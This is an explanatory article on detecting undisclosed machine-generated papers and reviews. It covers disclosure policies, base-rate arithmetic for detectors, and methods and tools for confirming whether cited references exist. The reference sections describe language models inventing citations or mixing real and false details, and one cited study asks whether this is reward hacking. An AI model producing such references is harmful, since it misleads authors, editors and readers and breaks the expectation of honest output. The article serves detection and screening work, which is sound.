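# Detecting undisclosed machine-generated work: which signs can be trusted

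## What is being looked for, and what a sign can show

Undisclosed machine-generated work is work that a language model or other text generator substantially produced and that someone presents as their own where readers expect disclosure. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Such programs came into everyday use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Editors, conference organisers, teachers and survey researchers now receive machine-written papers, peer reviews (researchers' reports on each other's submissions), essays and questionnaire answers that people submit as their own.

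Asking authors to disclose AI use has produced few disclosures. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70% of the journals in their wider sample had an AI policy. So anyone who wants to know whether AI was used has to look for signs. Misreading them can do harm, because conferences reject papers without review (a "desk rejection") and teachers accuse students on the basis of such signs.

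### Used, disclosed, checked

Screeners often treat three questions as one: whether a machine contributed to the work, whether the submitter disclosed that, and whether anybody checked what the machine produced. The questions are easy to confuse because a careless submission often fails on both disclosure and checking, but many real cases fail on only one of them.

In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper whose acknowledgements said that the authors had used an AI tool for partial language editing and had reviewed the content. *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), an article on Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, reports that five of the paper's 17 references do not appear to exist. The journal's editor-in-chief, who was also the paper's last author, told the site that the journal's software for detecting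 AI text had returned a negative result and that two of the authors had used ChatGPT to check the references. The software may have been right about the prose. The authors disclosed one use of AI but not the one that seems to have led to the false references, and they submitted unchecked output, meaning machine output that the submitter did not verify.

In another case, the authors may not have had to disclose their use of AI. Retraction Watch could not trace ten of the 15 references in a letter in *Intensive Care Medicine* (*Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference*). The authors said they had used generative AI to turn PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify articles in a medical database, into a formatted list. The journal exempts AI-assisted copy editing, including formatting changes, from declaration, but it requires humans to be accountable for the final text. The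 editor retracted the letter, citing the references and a faulty peer review. The corresponding author's institution argued that a correction would have been fairer, since the publisher permitted this use of AI.

A non-existent reference, meaning a citation to a work that nobody ever published, need not involve a machine either. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found nearly 400 citations of "The art of writing a scientific article", an article Elsevier had made up to show authors how to format a reference. Most of the citing papers came from conference proceedings, and Harzing attributes the citations to authors who filled in a template and forgot to delete the example. The citations could show only that nobody had checked those reference lists.

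Sometimes a sign correctly points to a machine, but the screener names the wrong one. The publisher Sage retracted a February 2022 article full of tortured phrases, which are odd substitutes for standard technical terms, such as "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance". Its retraction notice linked such phrases to large language models. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who catalogues them, objected that they come from older word-swapping programs and that the article appeared months before ChatGPT. Sage corrected the notice (Retraction Watch, *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases*).

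Even solid evidence that a model contributed to a work does not establish whether publishing rules allowed the contribution, or whether anyone disclosed or verified it (*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, 2026).

### Rules with different targets

The question to ask about a submission depends on the rule the submitter agreed to. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, set two policies for its 2026 edition. Policy 1 requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. An author may let a model draft whole sections, provided the author discloses this in both the paper and the submission form. Policy 2 makes authors and reviewers responsible for their contributions, so a substantial falsehood from the model counts as the author's own violation of the conference's code of ethics. A paper can breach either policy while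 complying with the other. Reviewers must also protect confidentiality, which they may break by pasting an unpublished paper into a chatbot.

The organisers enforced their policies where they could get evidence. In November 2025 ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. It would run detection tools only to choose papers for closer inspection, and would act only if an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions) or a more senior colleague found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. ICLR's retrospective, published the following March, described two main routes. The organisers sent area chairs a list of reviews that two detectors had both rated as entirely machine-written, to weigh as one aspect of review quality. They also desk-rejected papers with confirmed non-existent references, after at least three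 people had looked at each. Both routes mostly serve Policy 2. An author who used a model without disclosing it, then verified every line, was unlikely to be penalised despite plainly breaking Policy 1.

ICLR refined its disclosure rules for 2027 in its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which requires every paper to include a disclosure section. Authors must report uses such as refining hypotheses, assisting with proofs or interpreting results, but the conference only recommends disclosing the use of LLMs to draft parts of the paper or format references. Detectors pick up machine drafting, so even a correct flag on a 2027 paper does not by itself establish a breach.

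Other organisers have chosen other targets:

- The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put some of its 2026 reviewers under a rule that banned language models outright. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, announced penalties for those who broke it and added that they were making no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The target is use and nothing else.
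- The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, goes after unchecked output. Authors risk a year's suspension over "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as its scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026).
- NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, required papers in its track for argumentative "position papers" to be substantially human-written, with AI for copy-editing only.

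The NeurIPS rule is the most debatable of these, because it restricts use partly out of concern about checking. The conference's chairs argue that authors who submit AI text leave reviewers to verify it, and that outsiders often cannot tell responsible users from irresponsible ones. An author who checked every sentence can fairly object that the rule punishes the wrong thing. The chairs answer that the research community should not have to do the extra work that finer distinctions would require. Under this rule, a screener has to show heavy use, and an accurate reference list does not clear the author.

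### Kinds of evidence and their error rates

Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A marker is a feature of a document that anyone can verify, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. A text classifier, which vendors sell as an "AI detector", is a program that estimates from style alone whether a machine wrote a passage. A planted instruction is hidden text that organisers put into a document so that a language model reading it will leave a recognisable trace in its output. A behavioural signal comes from how somebody produced or submitted the work, such as its timing, volume or editing history.

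Comparing these signs requires some terms from medical testing. The false positive rate is the share of honest items that a check wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of items the check is meant to catch that it misses. The base rate is the share of all screened items that are what the check looks for. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears in machine-generated work than in honest work. The clinical guide *Likelihood ratios* explains that doctors compute it by dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate. The result does not depend on how common the disease is.

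Suppose someone runs a check on 10,000 items, and it catches 90% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Its false negative rate is 10%, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90.

| Base rate | Machine-written items | Correct flags | Honest items | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 9,900 | 99 | 48% |

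The check is the same in both rows. When only one item in a hundred is machine-written, there are so many honest items that the 1% wrongly flagged outnumber the machine-written items the check catches. The likelihood ratio is a quicker way to get the same result. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that an item is machine-written are 1 to 99 before the check. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, making them 90 to 99, slightly worse than even.

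Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through a check that catches 95% of machine-written items and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. About 16% of its flags are right when 1% of all items are machine-written, and 95% are right when half are. At the 1% rate, 48% of flags are right for the check in the table with the lower false positive rate, although it catches slightly fewer machine-written items. For rare offences the false positive rate matters far more than the catch rate, so effort is better spent on lowering it.

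Real base rates differ this much even within one conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), an analysis by the company behind a widely used classifier, rated about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully machine-generated, but only several hundred of some 19,000 papers. If those figures are right, about 96% of the flags from the check in the table would be correct for reviews, and about 65% for papers, where the base rate is around 2%. But the figures come from a classifier and include its errors. If a check with a 1% false positive rate flags 1% of a pile, every flag could be wrong.

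When counting false positives, "honest" has to mean honest under the rule in force. A classifier that flags a paper whose author used a model, disclosed it and verified the result has correctly detected use, but the flag is a false positive for a screener enforcing ICLR's 2026 policies. A check therefore has a separate error rate for each question it is used to answer, and vendors normally measure only the error rate for detecting use.

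According to Schnell, a detector's "98% AI-generated" may be, among other things, a transformed model score or the estimated fraction of sentences that look machine-made, though an instructor will probably read it as a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. NeurIPS's score was the percentage of text windows that the program flagged. The chairs used windows of about 100 words, shorter than the program's default of 250 to 350, and warned that a score of 100% does not mean a machine wrote all of the text. Even if a score were a true probability, it would depend on an assumed base rate, which may not match the classroom's. An instructor could be certain only if no honest writer could have produced the text.

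### Once people know of the check

Some submitters change what they do after reading policies and news. An adaptive user is someone who knows which checks a screener applies and alters the work, or their own conduct, to pass them. This can be a good thing. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a standardised test. The examiner wants students to put their effort into studying the material rather than into cheating or tricks specific to the test format, but either may raise the score.

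*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formalizes the distinction between improvement and gaming. In its model, a person with features x faces a decision rule f and can make a change a at a cost c. The person picks the change that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), the rule's output minus the cost of the change. The rule encourages improvement if the average true quality of people's work is higher after they adapt than before. If people have changed only the rule's verdict, they are gaming it.

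This gives two questions to ask about any screening check. How hard is it for an adaptive user to remove the sign, compared with doing the work honestly? And does removing the sign fix the work, or only hide where it came from?

An author who knows that a journal looks up every citation can avoid trouble by looking them up beforehand. This takes about as much work as an honest author has already done, and it leaves a reference list that readers can use. The journal will catch fewer people but loses nothing, because its objection was to unverified references. However, a list of real works does not show that the author read them, and it is no evidence of whether a machine wrote the text.

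Writers can remove stylistic signs with almost no effort. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, report that "delve" and several other words that ChatGPT overuses became markedly rarer in the abstracts of new papers soon after people pointed them out in early 2024. Removing such words doesn't correct any false claims in a paper or disclose the use of a language model.

This second kind of adaptation also makes things worse for honest people. Suppose nine in ten of the users whom the check in the table used to catch learn to remove the sign, so that it now catches only 9% of machine-written items. Honest writers have no reason to change, so the check still wrongly flags 1% of them. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9. At a base rate of 10%, only half of the flags are now right, and at 1% only about 8% are. The check wrongly flags as many honest writers as before, but they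 now make up a larger share of everyone flagged, alongside the few machine users who did not remove the sign.

How to fix a violation depends on the rule. Under a disclosure rule, the author adds the disclosure, and under ICML's ban, the reviewer writes the review themselves. Changing only the style fixes nothing under any of these rules, although it does no harm if the author has already disclosed and verified everything.

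Miller and colleagues show that a check that looks only at a symptom, rather than at the substance of the work, can still encourage improvement if changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. For example, a non-existent reference is a symptom of not checking, and the obvious way to get rid of it is to check. Judging a check therefore means considering the effort involved each time, and that effort changes as tools do. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the hard part for arXiv is testing and installing new countermeasures, given their "short useful lifetime, as AI tools evolve and users react". A false negative rate measured before users knew of the check is therefore a best case, and may already be out of date.

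## Checking whether the cited works exist

A screener can check whether the works in a paper's reference list exist without judging the paper's prose. Public databases hold records of most published research. Publishers supply records to Crossref when they register a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are free general indexes, DBLP covers computer science, and Google Scholar has very wide coverage but blocks automated searches. A program can look up thousands of references in these databases within half an hour. But a lookup can also fail for a real work, and in most reference lists this is far more common than a citation to a work that doesn't exist.

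### What can be wrong with a reference

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) sorts faulty references in student dissertations by how hard they are to catch. The easiest to catch cite works that do not exist. Harder ones mix true and false bibliographic details, or give correct details for a real work that does not support the claim.

A wholly invented reference can look ordinary. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) checked computing-education papers and found a reference to "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", supposedly from a 2025 conference. The proceedings contain no such paper, and searches did not find the title anywhere. Of the 30 false references they confirmed, only 13 were wholly invented, while the other 17 credited a real title to at least some people who did not write it. One of these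 gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had nothing to do with it.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls these mixtures chimeric references. Each part is plausible and some parts are real, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. Two of the nine that İlter found included the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. One cited the real paper Self-Refine with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looks up that number will find a real paper and may well stop checking.

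How common each type of false reference appears to be depends on the search method. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found 100 false references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. According to Mohammad Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero's program flagged whatever it could not verify online, and staff then checked each flag. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted versions of real references. A search that begins with works nobody can find will turn up more total fabrications than one that begins with mismatched authors, as half of Denny's did.

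Screeners also need to distinguish false references from careless ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but treats a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no work has that combination. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) use nearly the same rule in *Phantom References*, counting only non-existent works and substantial author mismatches as false. Denny and colleagues do not count a reference as false if it merely leaves authors out.

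Even a wrong title can be an honest mistake. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found 16 conference papers that cited the AugMix paper under the same wrong title, and traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site that hosts many conferences' submissions. There is no agreed definition of a fabricated citation, and the choice can change which checking tool ranks first, as Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK* when they changed how they scored real works with inaccurate details.

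Looking up a reference will not reveal that a real work fails to support the claim it is cited for. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, think this problem is more common than invented titles and much harder to detect. Ali and Elawady advise markers to read the passages cited for a dissertation's central claims. The methods below check only whether a work exists and whether its details are right.

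### The matching procedure

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and they report how many references were still unmatched after each stage. Their pipeline, with a last step added for anyone who has to judge individual papers, runs as follows:

1. Extract the reference list. Zhao and colleagues read it from the authors' own bibliography files where they could, and otherwise used a program that recovers references from PDFs.
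2. Split each entry into its fields: title, authors, year, venue and any identifier.
3. Search for the work in several databases. Zhao and colleagues searched by title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and accepted close matches. This matched 95.1% of references.
4. Remove entries that are not academic works, such as web pages. A language model did this sorting, which brought the unmatched share down to 2.33%.
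5. Parse the failures again, since the program may have cut the title in the wrong place, and repeat the search. That left 1.54%.
6. Search more widely. Zhao and colleagues queried Google Scholar through a third-party service. They accepted a reference if a clearly matching record came up, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.
7. Have a person look up whatever remains.

Zhao and colleagues compared the share of unmatched references before and after language models spread, and attributed the increase to invented references. They could do this without deciding whether each reference was real. An editor deciding about one paper has no such baseline and so needs the seventh step.

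Extracting references from PDFs deserves more care than it usually gets. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved. İlter rechecked the figure after a reader's question and withdrew it in November. The original program had read the references from PDFs, and where a PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the program submitted the DOI and the words after it as a single code, which failed. The program had also found no citations in 16 of the papers.

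İlter then read the references from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful ones by hand. This time 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated, and none of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms. The new figure also has weaknesses, since nobody independently repeated İlter's judgements and most of them relied on database records rather than a fresh search. Four references remained unresolved, but counting all four as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

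A program also has to distinguish "not found" from "not checked". Databases limit how many queries they answer, and a tool that treats an unanswered query as a missing paper will flag real papers as invented. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Hallucination Detector* that their tool has this problem. It relies on Semantic Scholar alone and gives a reference a score of zero if the service is too busy to reply.

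A match can also mislead, because some databases list invented works that they picked up from papers citing them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a nonexistent paper that Google Scholar lists for a 2024 conference. Stringhini and Blackburn, in *Is This the Real Life?*, report finding similar Google Scholar entries while screening submissions as conference chairs. The entries had no PDF, and the papers citing them were themselves AI-generated. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their sixth step, which accepts a title that several papers cite, could therefore accept some invented works. It is safer to accept a match only when it leads to the paper or the publisher's page.

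### Which details give an invention away

Neralla and colleagues ran their checker on GPTZero's 100 known fabrications and recorded how well each field matched the closest real paper. The tool scores title, authors and venue from 0 to 100 and combines them:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The checker labels a reference verified if it scores 80 or above, partial from 60 to 79, and likely hallucinated below 60. It labeled 66 of the fabricated references likely hallucinated, 28 partial, and 6 verified.

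Wrong author names exposed most of the fabrications. The average author score was 8, so hardly any of the cited surnames belonged to the matching paper. The average title score was 62, and 94 among the partial matches, so a check on titles alone would have passed many fakes. Venue scores did not rise or fall consistently with the verdict. The author errors fit the results in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), where models asked for references named a real paper in more than four out of ten responses but often got the authors wrong.

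The formula gives the most weight to the title, which is the least useful field, and this explains several of the misses. When the tool cannot read the venue, it uses the title score instead. A reference with a perfect title, one correct author out of three and no readable venue therefore scores 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, and the tool marks it as verified. Two of the six misses had exactly this score. In two others, the tool could not read any authors, so it used the title score in their place.

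These results probably overstate how well author checks work. GPTZero's program had already flagged every reference in the set, so the set excluded fabrications that such programs miss. It also contained no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Comparing authors worked much less well in İlter's audit, which started from complete reference lists. It flagged 67 references whose titles resembled a real work but whose authors differed, and only four of them were fabricated. It caught two of the nine chimeric references. For five of the other seven, searching for the altered title did not find the real paper, so there was no author list to compare.

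Most author mismatches have an ordinary explanation. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed to disagree with the publisher's records. In 229 cases the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data was wrong, and another 188 were acceptable variants. Only 225 contained real errors in the author field, and the most common by far was a missing author. Stringhini and Blackburn add that people often cite a chapter under the book editor's name, or a company report under the company's name. A missing name is therefore weak evidence, but a list of entirely different people under a real title is much stronger evidence if only one work has that title.

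### How the tools perform

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand and judged to be bad (33) or good (71). The last three columns below are calculated from their counts. Precision is the share of flagged references that are bad.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
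|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 51% | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 48% | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 39% | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 75% | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 28% | 1.9 |

HalRef flagged good references as readily as bad ones, so its flags were uninformative. A flag from any of the other tools roughly doubled the odds that a reference was bad. About half of their flags were correct, but only because almost a third of the references in the test were bad. If 1% of references were bad, about 2% of RefChecker's flags would be correct.

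This is a very small test. The references came from three documents, and 26 of the 33 bad ones were in a single document. Even if the references were independent, 71 good ones would only narrow RefChecker's false positive rate to between about 39% and 62%. They are not independent, because one awkward reference format can make a tool fail on every reference in a document.

Results for the same tools vary widely between tests. Stringhini and Blackburn, who wrote Hallucinator, tried it on 50 of the NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found fabrications. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and they confirmed 107. Of the 65 wrong flags, 32 came from parsing errors, 23 from author lists and 10 from works missing from the databases. The false positive rate was about 2.6%, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. The developers had tuned the program on computer-science papers, and they warn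 that the databases omit some publishers in fields such as law and social science. Badalova and Mayr also point to limits on database access and to extra components that users must configure correctly.

The false positive rate also depends on what a screener counts as a flag. RefChecker, for example, reports both errors and warnings. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that RefChecker found no errors and 19 warnings in the paper's own 26 references. All 19 warnings were harmless, and most were for citing the preprint of a paper later published in a journal or conference. The false positive rate would be 73% if warnings counted as flags and zero if only errors did. An organiser can find the rate for their own venue by running a tool on its papers from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag will be false.

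Kim and colleagues avoided the PDF problem by testing with 2,526 cleanly formatted entries. Checking whether each DOI worked caught 22% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones. Among language models working from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of false references and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% and wrongly flagged 70%. Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its catch rate from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false positive rate from 41% to 48%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Most models were also too quick to flag papers published after their training data ended, which disadvantages authors who cite recent work.

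The best results came from running a rule-based program first, then using a language model only for the entries the program could not settle. This combination caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they present these figures as an upper bound on performance.

Many screeners will paste a reference list into a chatbot to check it. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models judged 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models' access to search may not have been working properly. Newer models are better at catching invented references. Ali and Elawady planted ten non-existent references and ten with corrupted details among 100 citations from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent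 ones and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, though both were less reliable on the corrupted details. Ali and Elawady do not report how many sound references the chatbots flagged, which is the figure an examiner most needs. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes another test in which commercial models such as GPT-5.2 caught many fakes but flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

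A tool that rarely flags sound references can still be wrong about most of its flags. Xu and colleagues ran their program on 2.2 million references in conference papers, and it wrongly flagged fewer than one sound reference in a thousand. On inspection, though, only 739 of the 2,530 flagged references, or 29%, were invalid. Of the rest, 1,301 were real works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources.

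It is much less clear how many false references the program missed. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that it had passed, found no false ones and concluded that it misses few. But even with none in a sample of 400, up to about 0.75% of the references it passed could be false, which would be some 16,000 missed references. The program also compared only titles, so it would pass a real title with invented authors.

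### Flags in an honest reference list

A low rate of false flags per reference can still mean that many honest papers are flagged, though people tend to read the rate as if it applied to whole papers. Suppose that 1.54% of sound references fail to match, the share that Zhao and colleagues had left unmatched before they turned to Google Scholar. An honest paper with 40 references then has a 0.9846⁴⁰, or about 54%, chance of having them all match, and so about a 46% chance of at least one failure. With 100 references, the chance of at least one failure is 79%.

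This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real venue. The 1.54% includes invented references, so the rate for sound references alone must be lower. The calculation also assumes that each reference fails independently, but in practice failures cluster. In İlter's audit, four of the 50 papers accounted for 21 of the 41 faulty identifiers. Clustering means that fewer honest papers are flagged, but the unlucky ones get several flags, which look more damning than one.

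Other screenings suggest similar or somewhat lower rates. Ali and Elawady cite a report that GPTZero marked 9,000 of 700,000 citations in ICLR 2026 submissions for manual checking. At that rate, 1.3%, an honest list of 40 references would have about a 40% chance of a flag. İlter's first automatic pass over clean source files left 0.54% as candidate fabrications, which would give the same list a 19% chance. Most of those candidates turned out to be real, and eight of the 13 actual fabrications had been labelled "partial match" instead. At any of these rates, a rule that acted on a single unconfirmed flag would catch a large share of honest authors.

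### Confirming a flag by hand

A tool can only report that it did not find a match, but a person can look where the work is supposed to be. When Xu and colleagues could not trace a paper cited from a 2021 conference, they went through that conference's complete proceedings and confirmed that it was not there. Denny and colleagues had one person search for each of their 464 suspicious references and a second person repeat the search for those without a credible record, using databases, publishers' pages and the open web. They called a reference false only if these searches failed and the entry also contained something demonstrably untrue, such as a starting page on which no paper begins. Of the 464 references, 30 met both conditions.

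Some invented references are hard to recognize even for people who know the field well. Stringhini and Blackburn describe one attributed to a fellow conference chair. It was so plausible that the chair had to check their own publication list to be sure they had not written it.

Automatic scanning costs very little. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of RefChecker's scan of one venue at about $0.04 a paper. At that rate, scanning a conference with 19,000 submissions would cost roughly $760. The time needed to check the flags by hand varies more. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to check each of Xu and colleagues' 2,530 flags at least twice. Stringhini and Blackburn sorted through their 172 flags in minutes because their program provides a ready-made Google Scholar search for each one.

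Authors can often resolve a flagged reference faster than anyone else, since they should know where they found the work. Denny and colleagues want tools to send flagged references back to authors before a paper goes out for review, and Stringhini and Blackburn made their program public partly so that authors could run it themselves.

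## What a non-existent reference proves

If someone looks for a cited work where it should be and doesn't find it, few people will dispute that the reference is false, but they may disagree about what that proves. An editor could take it as proof of carelessness or as proof that a machine wrote the paper. The second conclusion needs much more evidence than the first, and how much more depends on how often invented references occur and how they get into papers.

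### How common they are

The largest count comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose matching procedure is described above. They covered papers from January 2020 to August 2025 on the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv (for biology), on SSRN (working papers in social science and law), and in a 10% sample of PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles).

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented from the change over time in the share they could not match, without deciding whether any particular reference was invented. In all four collections that share stayed roughly level until late 2022 and then rose. They treat the early level as the error rate of their own pipeline and count only the excess as invented. If u is the share of references that fail to match now and b the share that failed before, the estimated share of invented references is u − b.

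If b is 0.4% and u is 0.8%, a collection of a million references probably contains about 4,000 invented references and another 4,000 references to real works that the program couldn't find. The method can't tell the two groups apart. The chance that any one unmatched reference is invented is (u − b)/u, here one half, and it is the same for every paper in the collection. When Zhao and colleagues study which authors cite invented works, they likewise give each unmatched reference a probability of being invented that depends on its date and not on the paper it came from. An editor can't use this probability against an author, because it would be the same for every other author with an unmatched reference that month.

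The estimate also assumes that b stayed the same. If databases had become slower to index new work after 2022, or authors had begun citing more material that databases don't hold, some of the excess would be real works. Such changes are unlikely to explain most of the excess, since the rate had been steady for almost three years and then rose in four collections whose references Zhao and colleagues obtained in different ways. Matching only titles causes an error in the other direction, because a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as real.

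| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in share of papers with half or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PMC | 0.27% | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

From these rates, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025. Their data stopped in August, so they assumed that the trends held until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PMC, where they had to scale up from the 10% sample.

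The last two columns matter most to a screener. The typical affected paper has a few invented references among many real ones, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem does not come from a few people producing thoroughly contaminated manuscripts. That is right if one counts papers, but on SSRN the worst papers probably hold more of the invented references than all the lightly affected papers together, provided their reference lists are of average length. SSRN lists average 64 entries, so a paper with half its list invented has 32 false references, while a paper in the lightest group has at most six.

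Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, led an audit that counted fabricated references, and he and his colleagues published it as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), their automated system scanned 2.5 million open-access papers in PMC from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Among the 97.1 million references it could check, it found 4,046 fake ones, in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fake references.

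Topaz told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that false alarms were the hardest technical problem and that the system reached 91% accuracy once independent reviewers had checked its results. If that means 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, about 360 of the 4,046 are real works. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the method in the letter had been validated on 500 records but that the letter gave too little detail about it.

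In both audits the steepest rise begins in mid-2024, but the levels differ widely. The PMC papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled average 51 references, so an excess of 0.27% works out at about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* letter's figure, as 林 reports it, is 56.9 per 10,000, about 24 times lower. It covers the same archive at a later date, early 2026.

Some of the gap between the two estimates must come from their methods. Topaz and colleagues counted only references that their system individually judged to be fabricated, and it never checked roughly 28 million of the 125 million references they collected. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argued that these lacked working identifiers and would include the most blatant fakes. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues would be too high if anything besides invention raised the unmatched rate after 2022.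 The rise is well established, but neither estimate of the level is settled.

Russinovich and colleagues ran their RefChecker program on the final versions of papers at four computer-science conferences. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed the check, but about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. Requiring two flagged references gives only limited protection against false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged 0.7% of sound references and its errors were independent, about one in twenty papers with 50 references would get two or more flags from false alarms alone. The increases that Russinovich and colleagues see at several of the conferences after ChatGPT's release are more persuasive, because the tool's false alarms should have been about as common before the release.

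Smaller audits that confirmed individual references found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. Denny and colleagues required proof that an entry was untrue, and found invented references in 2.3% of the papers at the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a computing-education conference.

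### From a false entry to the paper around it

A reference confirmed as invented is strong evidence that nobody checked the entry as it appears, unless an author knew it was false. The *Lancet* letter, as extracted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026), lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers), intentional misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible causes. We can't tell from a single entry whether the cause was deceit or neglect. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

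The words "in the form in which it appears" are there because of Topaz's experience. He told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools invent things, had checked all the citations. The tool had added a false one that he missed, and a journal editor queried it. So even this first conclusion is about an entry, not an author's general habits.

People who use no AI also often fail to check their references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Researchers who copy an entry from someone else's list also copy any mistakes in it.

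A non-existent reference doesn't prove that a language model invented it, because a false reference can be older than the models. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) traces one that named two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, who had published on related topics but had never written the work. Papers dated 2019 and 2021 cited it before ChatGPT existed, although people had assumed that a chatbot made it up. Tay thinks that Google Scholar's entries for non-existent works, described above, help such references spread, because the next author who searches for the title finds an entry for it.

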